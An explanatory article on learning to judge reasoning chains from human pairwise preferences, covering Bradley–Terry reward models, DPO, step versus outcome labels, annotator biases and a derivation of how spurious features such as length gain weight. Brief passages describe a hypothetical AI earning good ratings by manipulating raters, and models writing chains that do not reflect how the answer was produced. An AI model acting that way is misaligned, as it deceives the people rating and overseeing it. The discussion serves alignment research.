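# Learning Reasoning from Human Preferences When the Training Data Contain Shortcuts

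## How human comparisons of reasoning train a model

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain, chain of thought or trace, before they answer a question. One way to improve these chains is to show people two of them for the same problem, ask which is better, and train the model on many thousands of such choices. This method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude more helpful. When developers apply it to reasoning, they hope the model will learn to draw inferences that people would judge valid.

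A step is valid if it follows from the premises of the problem and the earlier steps. Validity is distinct from the truth of the final answer and from a step's other merits. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists validity alongside groundedness, coherence and utility, and notes that one step can fail on several of these at once.

In an example word problem, Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 9 to her brother and divides the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pencils does each friend get?

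- Solution A: "Four boxes of 12 hold 48 pencils. After giving away 9, Maya has 48 − 9 = 39 left. Divided among 3 friends, that makes 39 ÷ 3 = 13 each."
- Solution B: "Four boxes of 12 hold 48 pencils. Divided among 3 friends, that makes 48 ÷ 3 = 16 each."

B's arithmetic is correct, but B skips the subtraction, so its second step does not follow from the problem. A is longer, its steps are valid and its answer is right. Almost anyone would choose A, and the training data would then show that A beat B but not why. A model would agree with this choice whether it had learned to prefer valid steps, right answers or three sentences over two.

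Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, make this ambiguity precise by describing each response as a list of numerical features of two kinds. Causal features determine the response's true quality. Spurious features correlate with people's choices in the training data, but the correlation may not hold later. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use the plainer term "core features" for the causal ones. In the pencil problem, validity is the core feature and length is a spurious one, because adding filler to B would not fix its reasoning. A right answer is valuable in itself, but it does not make the steps before it valid, so for a judge of reasoning it is a spurious feature, like length.

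Both papers assume that people's preferences depend only on the core features. This is an idealization, since Moya and colleagues themselves mention annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses even when quality is equal. The assumption therefore fits the preferences a developer would like to learn better than the ones annotators record.

### From a choice to a score

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how developers collect the comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The scale has a midpoint for ties unless it has an even number of points. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. The winning response may still be wrong, because the annotator judged only that it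 was better than the other one.

To learn from these records, developers usually assume a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that A wins is 0.73. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results because only the difference matters, so a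 score of 2 can't indicate whether a solution is valid without another solution's score for comparison.

A reward model computes such scores. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Training computes both scores for each pair and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. For the pencil pair, this raises A's score relative to B's. When the gap grows from 1 to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a recent family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained this way on human comparisons. It started from a language model with 72 billion parameters and passed through the data only once, because longer training gave worse results. The loss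 does not measure whether the reasoning is valid, and any feature that helps predict the winner can lower it.

The reward model then trains the policy, which is the model that writes the solutions. The policy receives a new problem and writes a solution, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring solutions become more probable. No person needs to look at these new solutions. The usual objective has two parts:

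$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first part is the average score of the solutions *y* that the policy π generates for problems *x*. The second penalizes π for differing from π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

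Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues proposed. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They start from a known solution to the objective above: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each solution, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, the same relation expresses the reward through the policy:

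$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor *Z* is the same for every solution to a given problem, so it cancels when B's reward is subtracted from A's. The difference goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy itself can then train on the comparisons. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has made A four times as probable as it was under the reference model, and B half as probable. The difference in implied reward is 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.04, and the probability that A wins is 0.74, about the same as with scores of 2 and 1. Under DPO the policy is in effect its own reward model, so a mistaken lesson from the comparisons reaches the policy directly rather than through a separate reward model. The original experiments covered sentiment, summarization and dialogue, and DPO was applied to multi-step reasoning later.

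### Labels on answers, on steps and on whole chains

Annotators can also label solutions one at a time. An outcome label records whether the final answer is right. In mathematics, a program can usually assign this label by matching the answer against a key, so outcome labels are very easy to collect. Their weakness is that they ignore how a solution reaches its answer. For example, a third solution to the pencil problem, C, reads "Maya has 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils, and 4 + 9 = 13, so each friend gets 13." C receives the same outcome label as A, even though it adds boxes to pencils.

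Real models produce chains like this. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12. They chose the example because its reasoning was bad, but it is real output from a model trained only on whether its final answers were right.

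A step label is a judgment on a single step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model learns from labels like these to score every step. Theirs estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Three steps at 0.95 therefore give a score of 0.86, and one step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score.

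Even step labels mix validity with usefulness. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral mark for a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake, which they defined to include any step that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Step labels also require someone competent to read every line. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. "Reliable" needs qualification, since Uesato and colleagues dropped about a fifth of their annotations, either because the annotators agreed too little with others or because the problems were ambiguous.

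A label on a whole chain is a single verdict on all its steps together, and the pairwise comparison of A with B is the usual form. It asks less of the annotator than a mark on every step, and it leaves open which step decided the matter. It also leaves the right answer tangled up with the valid steps, unless the two chains agree on the answer. Some recent work arranges exactly that. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sampled chains for 64,000 prompts, kept only those with verified right answers, and trained a reward model on comparisons between the survivors. *The Weakest Link* (2026) uses a similar comparison to evaluate finished models. Its judge sees two solutions with the right answer, writes a short explanation and then names a winner or a tie. (A reward model that writes out its reasons before the verdict in this way is a generative reward model.)

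In both cases a language model judges in place of people, though *The Weakest Link* checks its judge against human annotation. Such a scheme would compare A with C, and having the right answer could no longer decide the result, but length or clarity still could. The judge's instructions in *The Weakest Link* list clarity among the grounds for a verdict, along with rigor and completeness.

### Why people wanted feedback on the reasoning

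Outcome labels are often enough to train a model to give right answers, but the reasoning behind those answers may contain more mistakes. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one trained to imitate human-written solutions, using grade-school word problems. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But when the answer was right, the reasoning still contained a mistake in 19.8% of cases for the model trained on answers, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on solutions. These estimates are rough. The range is 7.9% to 31.7% for the model trained on answers and 4.8% to 18.0% for the model trained on solutions, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, and it matters to a pupil who reads a solution to learn the method, because the pupil needs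 the steps as much as the answer.

Lightman and colleagues add that feedback on steps shows where an error is, and that it directly rewards a model for following a chain that people endorse. People may not need to check steps that a program can check. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judgments of whether a chain looks plausible. Much reasoning outside mathematics and code has no such check, so people have to judge it.

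Abram Demski made a broader argument in *Pointing at Normativity*, a sequence of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. Around the start of 2021, he asked how a machine could learn norms that people recognize more easily than they can state, such as the correct use of a language. No rule, example or rating is a fully reliable guide to such norms, so Demski wanted systems that could take many kinds of feedback and revise how they interpret it. One kind was process-level feedback, his term for feedback on how a system reached its answer, given in addition to feedback on the answer itself.

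Demski's reason was that people can sometimes see a fault in a method when they see none in the result. Solution C is a harmless example. Demski was more concerned about a system that earns good ratings by manipulating the people who give them. Rating its results would reinforce the manipulation, but someone who could give feedback on the reasoning itself could mark that reasoning as the wrong kind.

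Demski also saw a difficulty that applies to any reward model. Nobody can approve every thought by hand, so the system must generalize from the reasoning people have judged to reasoning they have not. That generalization may be faulty, in which case it needs feedback too, as does whatever corrects it. He proposed keeping the judging part open to the same feedback as everything else, so that no top layer is exempt from it. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda on the Forum with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, thought the agenda described this regress well but objected that it never defines "process" or "feedback".

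The missing definition of "process" is a practical problem for training on reasoning chains. Demski meant the computation inside a system, but an annotator who compares A with B sees only text. As Uesato and colleagues warn, the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

### Three things the training might produce

Success could therefore mean any of three things, and having one does not guarantee the others.

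The training might produce a reward model that scores reasoning by its validity. This model would score A above C, and would still score the valid chain higher if the invalid one were longer or sounded more confident.

Training a policy on the judge's scores might produce one that writes valid chains of reasoning. A good judge makes this more likely but cannot ensure it, because the policy may start to write solutions unlike any in the comparisons, and the judge scores those less accurately. A policy trained with a poor judge could also learn to write valid chains, if valid steps happened to be the easiest way to get right answers.

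Or it might produce a policy whose answers depend on its chains. A policy could write solution A word for word but compute 13 some other way inside the network. Suppose someone changed the 39 in the chain to 36 and let the policy continue. If it still answered 13 instead of 12, the written division did not produce the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Comparing texts cannot select for faithfulness directly, because a faithful and an unfaithful copy of solution A have the same words and receive the same score.

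## What people judge when they compare two arguments

In the pencil problem, a preference for solution A over solution B fits a rule that favors valid steps, right answers or greater length. If the screen showed A with one step per line and B as a block of text, the annotator may instead have picked A for its neater layout.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, and less if the result was predictable. If 95% of annotators would choose A, the choice carries 0.29 bits on average. About which of the four rules the annotator used, it carries nothing, because all four predict A. Only pairs on which the rules disagree can separate them. Solution C, which adds 4 boxes to 9 pencils and gets 13, helps here:

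| Pair | Valid steps | Right answer | Greater length | Neater layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in separate lines, B as one block | A | A | A | A |
| A as one block, B padded and in separate lines | A | A | B | B |
| A, and C padded until it is longer, same layout | A | no preference | C | no preference |

An annotator who keeps choosing A in pairs like the last one is probably judging the steps. Someone who judges only by the answer has no reason to prefer either solution in such a pair and will pick at random, so it takes several of these pairs to tell the two kinds of annotator apart.

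Valid steps and the right answer don't favor different solutions in any row. That can't happen in the pencil problem, because steps that all follow from the problem lead to 13, but it can happen with factual questions. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California's at 39.24 million, and infers that Texas has more people. The inference is valid, but the answer is wrong because the Texas figure is wrong.

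Some ways of building data make the ambiguity worse. Lambert describes mathematical datasets in which the chosen solution has the correct answer and the rejected one doesn't, so the right-answer rule fits every pair. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) instead uses 600 pairs of solutions to competition problems in which both solutions are right or both are wrong. The paper concludes that any preference within a pair must come from the reasoning process. That is slightly too strong, because the solutions can still differ in length, layout and tone.

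### Few people have compared whole chains

Little human preference data is public, so it is hard to tell how often the comparisons include pairs that separate the rules. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all their human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale with no option for a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The dataset's science and code portions presumably contain many worked solutions, but the annotators recorded an overall preference, which could reflect other qualities besides validity.

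Other projects use a similar format but a different question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 people compare long research reports by how well they met a reader's needs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. *The Weakest Link* uses nearly the right question, but puts it to a language model instead of people.

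There appears to be no large public dataset in which people read two whole reasoning chains and chose the one whose steps were more valid. Most of the evidence on how people judge reasoning therefore comes from psychology experiments on single arguments and from projects in which annotators marked chains step by step.

### Which errors average out

Suppose each annotator, independently of the others, prefers the valid chain 70% of the time. A majority vote of five annotators will be right 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 98%, so adding annotators reduces this random error. A reward model trained on enough such choices would learn a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The noise makes the gap smaller than it would be with careful annotators, but the gap still favors the valid chain.

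If a shared habit leads 70% of annotators to prefer the invalid chain on some pairs, the error is systematic. On those pairs, a majority vote of five annotators is right 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right less than 2% of the time. The learned gap approaches −0.85, and more data only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists possible sources of systematic error in human feedback, including limited attention, cognitive biases and idiosyncratic prior beliefs. One annotator's idiosyncratic beliefs bias all of that person's labels, but in a large pool of annotators with many different beliefs, the effect is much like noise. Biases that most annotators share do more lasting damage because they don't average out.

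The usual quality checks can't find mistakes that all the annotators share. *HelpSteer3-Preference* dropped pairs on which the three closest annotations lay more than two points apart, on the reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This filter removes careless and ambiguous cases, but it keeps pairs on which all the annotators made the same mistake, because their annotations agree.

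### Belief bias

People often accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested this on students with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half of the syllogisms were valid, and half of the valid ones and half of the invalid ones had believable conclusions.

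One of the invalid arguments has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If some cigarettes were inexpensive and the expensive ones were the only addictive things, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

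The students usually met the premises inside a passage of about 80 words in the style of a current affairs article. They were to assume that everything in it was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. These are the percentages who said yes:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
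| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. Logic did affect their judgments of unbelievable conclusions, where they accepted 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones. The pattern held in every group in the second experiment, including students who saw only the premises without the passage and students who did not have to explain their answers. For the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion logically followed. Students still said yes to two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

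In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for why logic affects people's judgments less when the conclusion is believable. Under "selective scrutiny", people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Under "misinterpreted necessity", they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and may accept one that is consistent with the premises but not proved by them.

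The difference matters for reasoning chains because each explanation suggests a different remedy. An annotator who scrutinizes selectively sees that solution C ends in 13, knows that 13 is right, and never checks 4 + 9. Hiding the answer might help. An annotator who misunderstands necessity reads every step but accepts any that the problem doesn't contradict, and so needs a better definition of necessity.

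In an experiment with 157 people, Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. The extra time suggests that people register the logic even when they answer according to their beliefs.

These participants judged syllogisms one at a time, and syllogisms have no intermediate steps. When an annotator compares A with C, both reach the same conclusion, so belief in the conclusion doesn't favor either one. This is a good reason to pair solutions that have the same answer. In the usual pair, one answer is right and the other wrong, so belief and validity tend to favor the same solution, and the bias cannot be detected from the label.

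### Outcome bias

Annotators may also know whether a solution turned out to be correct, for instance from an answer key. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied how knowing an outcome affects judgments of the reasoning that led to it. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind such decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. Each student saw a case once with a successful operation and once with a failed one, with other cases in between.

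The information behind the decision was the same in both versions, so the ratings should have been equal. They were equal in 46.4% of the 140 matched pairs. The student rated the successful version higher in 44.3% and the failed version higher in 9.3%.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the odds. The bias was larger in this experiment. Participants rated the decision with the better outcome higher in 60.0% of pairs and lower in 11.9%. When someone turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, the average rating of the decision was 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss, on a scale from −30 to 30.

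Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They fixed their main hypotheses in advance and showed each person only one version. On average, people rated the decision 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure.

People in the two studies differed on whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said no but showed the bias anyway. In the larger study, most people thought outcomes should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 said they should not, and they too rated the successful operation higher, at 1.71 against 0.96.

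Judging by results is sometimes sensible because, as Baron and Hershey explain, an outcome is evidence about a decision when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. An annotator who can't follow a solution is in a similar position. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers, about four in five of its correct answers came with error-free reasoning, so a correct answer is decent evidence of correct steps. But a label based on the answer provides no information beyond the answer key. The label is worth paying for only if the annotator has read the steps, and an annotator who has checked every step no longer needs the answer to judge the reasoning.

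### How far annotators agree about reasoning

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa or alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement can be very high on narrow tasks. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), people without special expertise followed written guidelines to mark the first mistake in each chain of reasoning, and alpha was 0.996 on a logical deduction task. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.82 on legal reasoning, for which the researchers wrote 11 guidelines, but that average comes from only 10 chains.

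Agreement is lower on broader questions. In *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (2024), three researchers rated 100 pieces of model reasoning on several aspects, including logicality, with a mean kappa of 0.56. Jacovi and colleagues collected five judgments on every step of more than 1,200 chains that answered trivia and estimation questions. Even after three pilot rounds to select and train annotators, alpha for the logical steps was only 0.46. In 18% of the chains, at least one step had no label that at least three of the five annotators chose.

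Annotators call about one logical step in eight incorrect in this dataset. At that rate, an alpha of 0.46 means that two annotators agree on about 88% of steps, but when one of them marks a step incorrect, the other does so only about 53% of the time. The disagreement is concentrated on the steps where a judge of validity is most needed.

In the *STATe-of-Thoughts* study, people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

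Jacovi and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. Among 52 disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference, and 29% an invalid inference earlier in the chain, with some steps having several causes. Only 8% involved specialized knowledge. Experts might therefore settle fewer of these disputes than one would hope, though the questions were not very technical, and expertise would matter more for a graduate-level proof. If annotators are asked to stop at the first mistake, as in the logical deduction task, they don't have to judge steps that build on it.

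Clearer instructions do not always resolve disagreement between annotators. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators judged reasoning steps for relevance, arithmetic, logical consistency and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely between annotators, even on arithmetic, although the researchers had clarified the guidelines after a pilot showed the same variation. They suspect that people reason in different styles.

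The guidelines may be partly responsible. They describe a consistent step as one whose conclusions follow from the assumptions, but add that consistency can also mean not contradicting earlier information, which is a looser standard. "Maya's friends are in her class" doesn't contradict anything in the pencil problem, but it doesn't follow from it either. An annotator who applies the looser standard would accept it, as misinterpreted necessity predicts, and would still be following the guidelines.

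More time and a fixed procedure might reduce errors of attention. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much, among the known faults of preference data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, annotators judging two research reports had to write down the query's requirements, read both reports in full without comparing them, reread them side by side, and only then choose. The researchers wanted to keep people from deciding after a few paragraphs, but they report no measurement of whether it worked.

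AISI leaves open whether annotators should get more time, since slower annotators produce fewer labels. It also leaves open whether annotators should discuss their judgments with each other and whether confident annotators should get more weight. A reference solution helps annotators find mistakes, but it also reveals the answer, and that kind of knowledge distorted ratings in the outcome experiments.

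### Valid, and judged valid

Calling the students in the belief-bias experiments wrong requires a standard that doesn't depend on their answers. Logic provides one, under which an argument is valid if no possible circumstance makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The world of expensive, addictive cigarettes makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid even if 92% of students accept it. This is the case for treating validity as independent of human judgment. That independence explains how a whole panel can be mistaken and why a program can check a formal proof.

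Much ordinary reasoning doesn't fit that definition. Some questions in Jacovi and colleagues' data require estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The premises of a good estimate support its conclusion without guaranteeing it, so nearly every estimate is invalid by the strict definition, even a careful one. The standards that make one estimate better than another seem closer to the norms that interested Demski, which people can recognize more easily than they can state.

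The best available standard for such cases may be the judgment people would reach after reading closely, hearing objections and taking their time. Someone who holds this view can still say the students were wrong, because most of them would presumably change their answer once they saw the counterexample.

On both views, an annotator's first verdict is evidence and can be mistaken. The views differ over disagreement that survives careful reading. If validity is independent of judgment, at least one annotator is wrong, and more work might show which. If considered judgment is the standard, there may be nothing left to discover, and "undecided" is the accurate label. AISI takes the first view for the problems on its agenda, assuming that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. Jacovi and colleagues published their disputed chains separately and left the labels open.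 Many of those disputes don't depend on which view is right, though. If a chain has an unclear unit or pronoun, its meaning isn't settled, and rewriting the sentence would help more than adding another annotator.

The standards people use in considered judgment depend on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes in a driving game that awards points for coins and for reaching a goal. A person can prefer the route that collected more points or the route whose moves came closer to the best possible play, and these may be different routes. Training people to use one of these standards brought their choices close to it. Rewording the question also shifted choices in some settings, though the game's scoring never changed. When people trained on one task moved to a new one, their choices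 no longer followed one of the two standards at all, perhaps because applying it was too tiring.

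## Why fitting comparisons can reward irrelevant features

Even if annotators judged only validity and ignored length, a model fitted to their choices might still learn to reward length. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues argue that this normally happens and that collecting more comparisons doesn't prevent it. Working through their derivation with two features supports much of the argument but also shows a large exception. If annotators choose by validity and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, full training on unlimited data leaves no weight on length.

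### Features, weights and two assumptions

Let φ be the list of a response's features, with validity as the only core feature and length as the only spurious one. Training uses Δφ, the winner's features minus the loser's. If the winner scores 1.5 higher on validity and 0.5 lower on length, Δφ is (1.5, −0.5).

The analysis assumes a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. DPO then has only the weights to adjust. If θ stands for how far they have moved from the reference model's weights, the loss on one comparison is

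$$\ell(\theta) = -\ln \sigma(\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A separate reward model with a linear score has the same loss with β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the results apply to it too.

Real language models have no fixed list of features, and training can change them in ways other than reweighting. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that the simplification is still roughly right for short fine-tuning, because the easiest way to lower the loss is probably to reweight features that the model already represents.

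The derivation also needs the assumption, which Moya and colleagues call invariance, that preferences depend only on the core features. Under this assumption, the true weight on length is zero, so any nonzero learned weight is a mistake.

The remaining assumption is that score differences are small, with βθ·Δφ well below 1 for nearly all pairs, so that σ(z) is close to the line ½ + z/4. The line is off by less than 0.02 for differences up to 1, and by up to 0.12 for differences up to 2. It fails badly on lopsided pairs. If 95% of annotators would choose solution A, the true score difference is 2.94, and the line gives an impossible probability of 1.24. The assumption is more reasonable early in training and for nearly even pairs.

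### Where training starts and where it settles

For each comparison, training moves the weights in the direction of Δφ. The size of the move is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the losing response. At the start that probability is ½ for every pair, so the average first step is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$$

where μ is the mean difference between winners and losers. If winners are longer on average, the first step raises the weight on length, whatever the reason they are longer.

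That alone doesn't show that the weight will last. As the weights grow, the model gives the losing responses less probability and the pushes get weaker. Replacing the curve with the line gives the average gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

The matrix Σ is the second moment of the differences. Its diagonal holds the average squared difference in each feature, and the other entries hold the average product of two differences. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

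$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of both differences but leaves their product unchanged, so Σ does not depend on who wins. The annotators' choices affect only μ.

Let β be 1, let both features have variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8, so that the more valid of two solutions is usually also the longer one. Suppose winners lead by 0.40 on validity and 0.32 on length, on average. The two equations are

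$$\theta_c + 0.8\,\theta_s = 0.80, \qquad 0.8\,\theta_c + \theta_s = 0.64$$

and the solution is a weight of 0.80 on validity and 0 on length. The first step raised the weight on length four fifths as much as the weight on validity, but by the end none of it is left.

Now suppose the labels slightly favor longer solutions, so that winners lead by 0.36 on length instead of 0.32. The right-hand side of the second equation becomes 0.72, and the weights become 0.62 and 0.22. This bias is hard to see in the labels. If the differences are normally distributed, it changes the probability of a choice by less than 3 percentage points on average.

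### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Solving the same equations for any μ and any correlation ρ gives the weight on length:

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[\frac{\mu_s}{1-\rho^2} - \frac{\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}\right]$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term mean bias because it comes from winners being longer on average. They call the second correlation leakage because it comes from the correlation between length and validity. With many features, matrices replace these numbers, but the solution still splits into the same two terms.

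| Winner's mean lead (validity, length) | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on length | Weight on validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.32 | 1.78 | −1.78 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.40, 0.36 | 2.00 | −1.78 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 0.40, 0 | 0 | −1.78 | −1.78 | 2.22 |

The leakage term is negative when the correlation is positive and winners are more valid, so its name is a little misleading. Moya and colleagues explain leakage as weight meant for core features that ends up on spurious ones, which sounds like an extra reward for length. In the last row, valid solutions tend to be longer, but winners are not longer than losers on average. That can only happen if annotators prefer the shorter of two equally valid solutions, and the model learns to penalize length. In the more common case, where winners are longer, the two terms have opposite signs.

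Both terms are divided by 1 − ρ², so a strong correlation magnifies any mismatch between them. At a correlation of 0.95, annotators who judge by validity alone would produce leads of 0.40 on validity and 0.38 on length. If the lead on length is 0.42 instead, the weights are 0.02 on validity and 0.82 on length. The excess of 0.04 is the same as before, but it now shifts nearly all the weight to length. Annotators who followed those weights would differ from annotators who judge by validity alone by about 5 percentage points per choice. When two features nearly always occur together, the comparisons contain little evidence about which one the annotators used, so a slight preference for one can give it nearly all the weight.

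### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons from the source with the slight lean. The estimated weight on length would be 0.22 with a standard error of about 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.03. The extra data makes the estimate more precise without reducing the weight, just as adding annotators did with a bias they all share.

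Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare the trained model with the best possible weights for the deployment data, and split the shortfall into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample. It shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data roughly halves it. The shift term comes from the difference between the training and deployment data. It depends on the weights that unlimited training data would give, so more data from the same source doesn't reduce it.

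The shift term also depends on what changes. If longer solutions are still more valid in use, a weight on length does no harm and may help. If the correlation reverses, so that longer solutions tend to be less valid, the average score gap between winners and losers falls from 0.33 to 0.17 with weights of 0.62 and 0.22. If the features are also normally distributed, the model scores the more valid solution higher in 95% of pairs before the reversal and 91% after. If the correlation merely disappears, length no longer pushes scores consistently in either direction, but its weight still adds noise.

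That loss is modest. The model would do worse than guessing after the reversal only if its weight on length were more than 1.25 times its weight on validity.

### When the two channels cancel

The weight on length is zero whenever μ_s = ρμ_c, as in the first example, where 0.32 = 0.8 × 0.40. Winners are then longer by exactly the amount one would expect from how much more valid they are.

This looks like a coincidence, but the Bradley–Terry model guarantees it. Suppose annotators choose with true weights θ*, which are zero on length. Take a pair in which solution A differs from B by d. A wins with a probability of about ½ + βθ*·d/4 and contributes d to the average when it does, while B contributes −d when it wins. The expected contribution is (β/2)(θ*·d)d, and averaging over pairs gives

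$$\mu = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma\,\theta^{*}$$

Substituting that into the equation for the settled weights gives θ = θ*. Training recovers the weights the annotators used, including the zero on length. The second example can be read the same way, with 0.62 and 0.22 as the weights of annotators who gave some credit for length.

The result doesn't depend on the straight-line approximation. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and utility is linear in the core features, the true weights also minimize the full loss, however large the score differences are. Full training on unlimited data would recover them, provided the features are not perfectly correlated.

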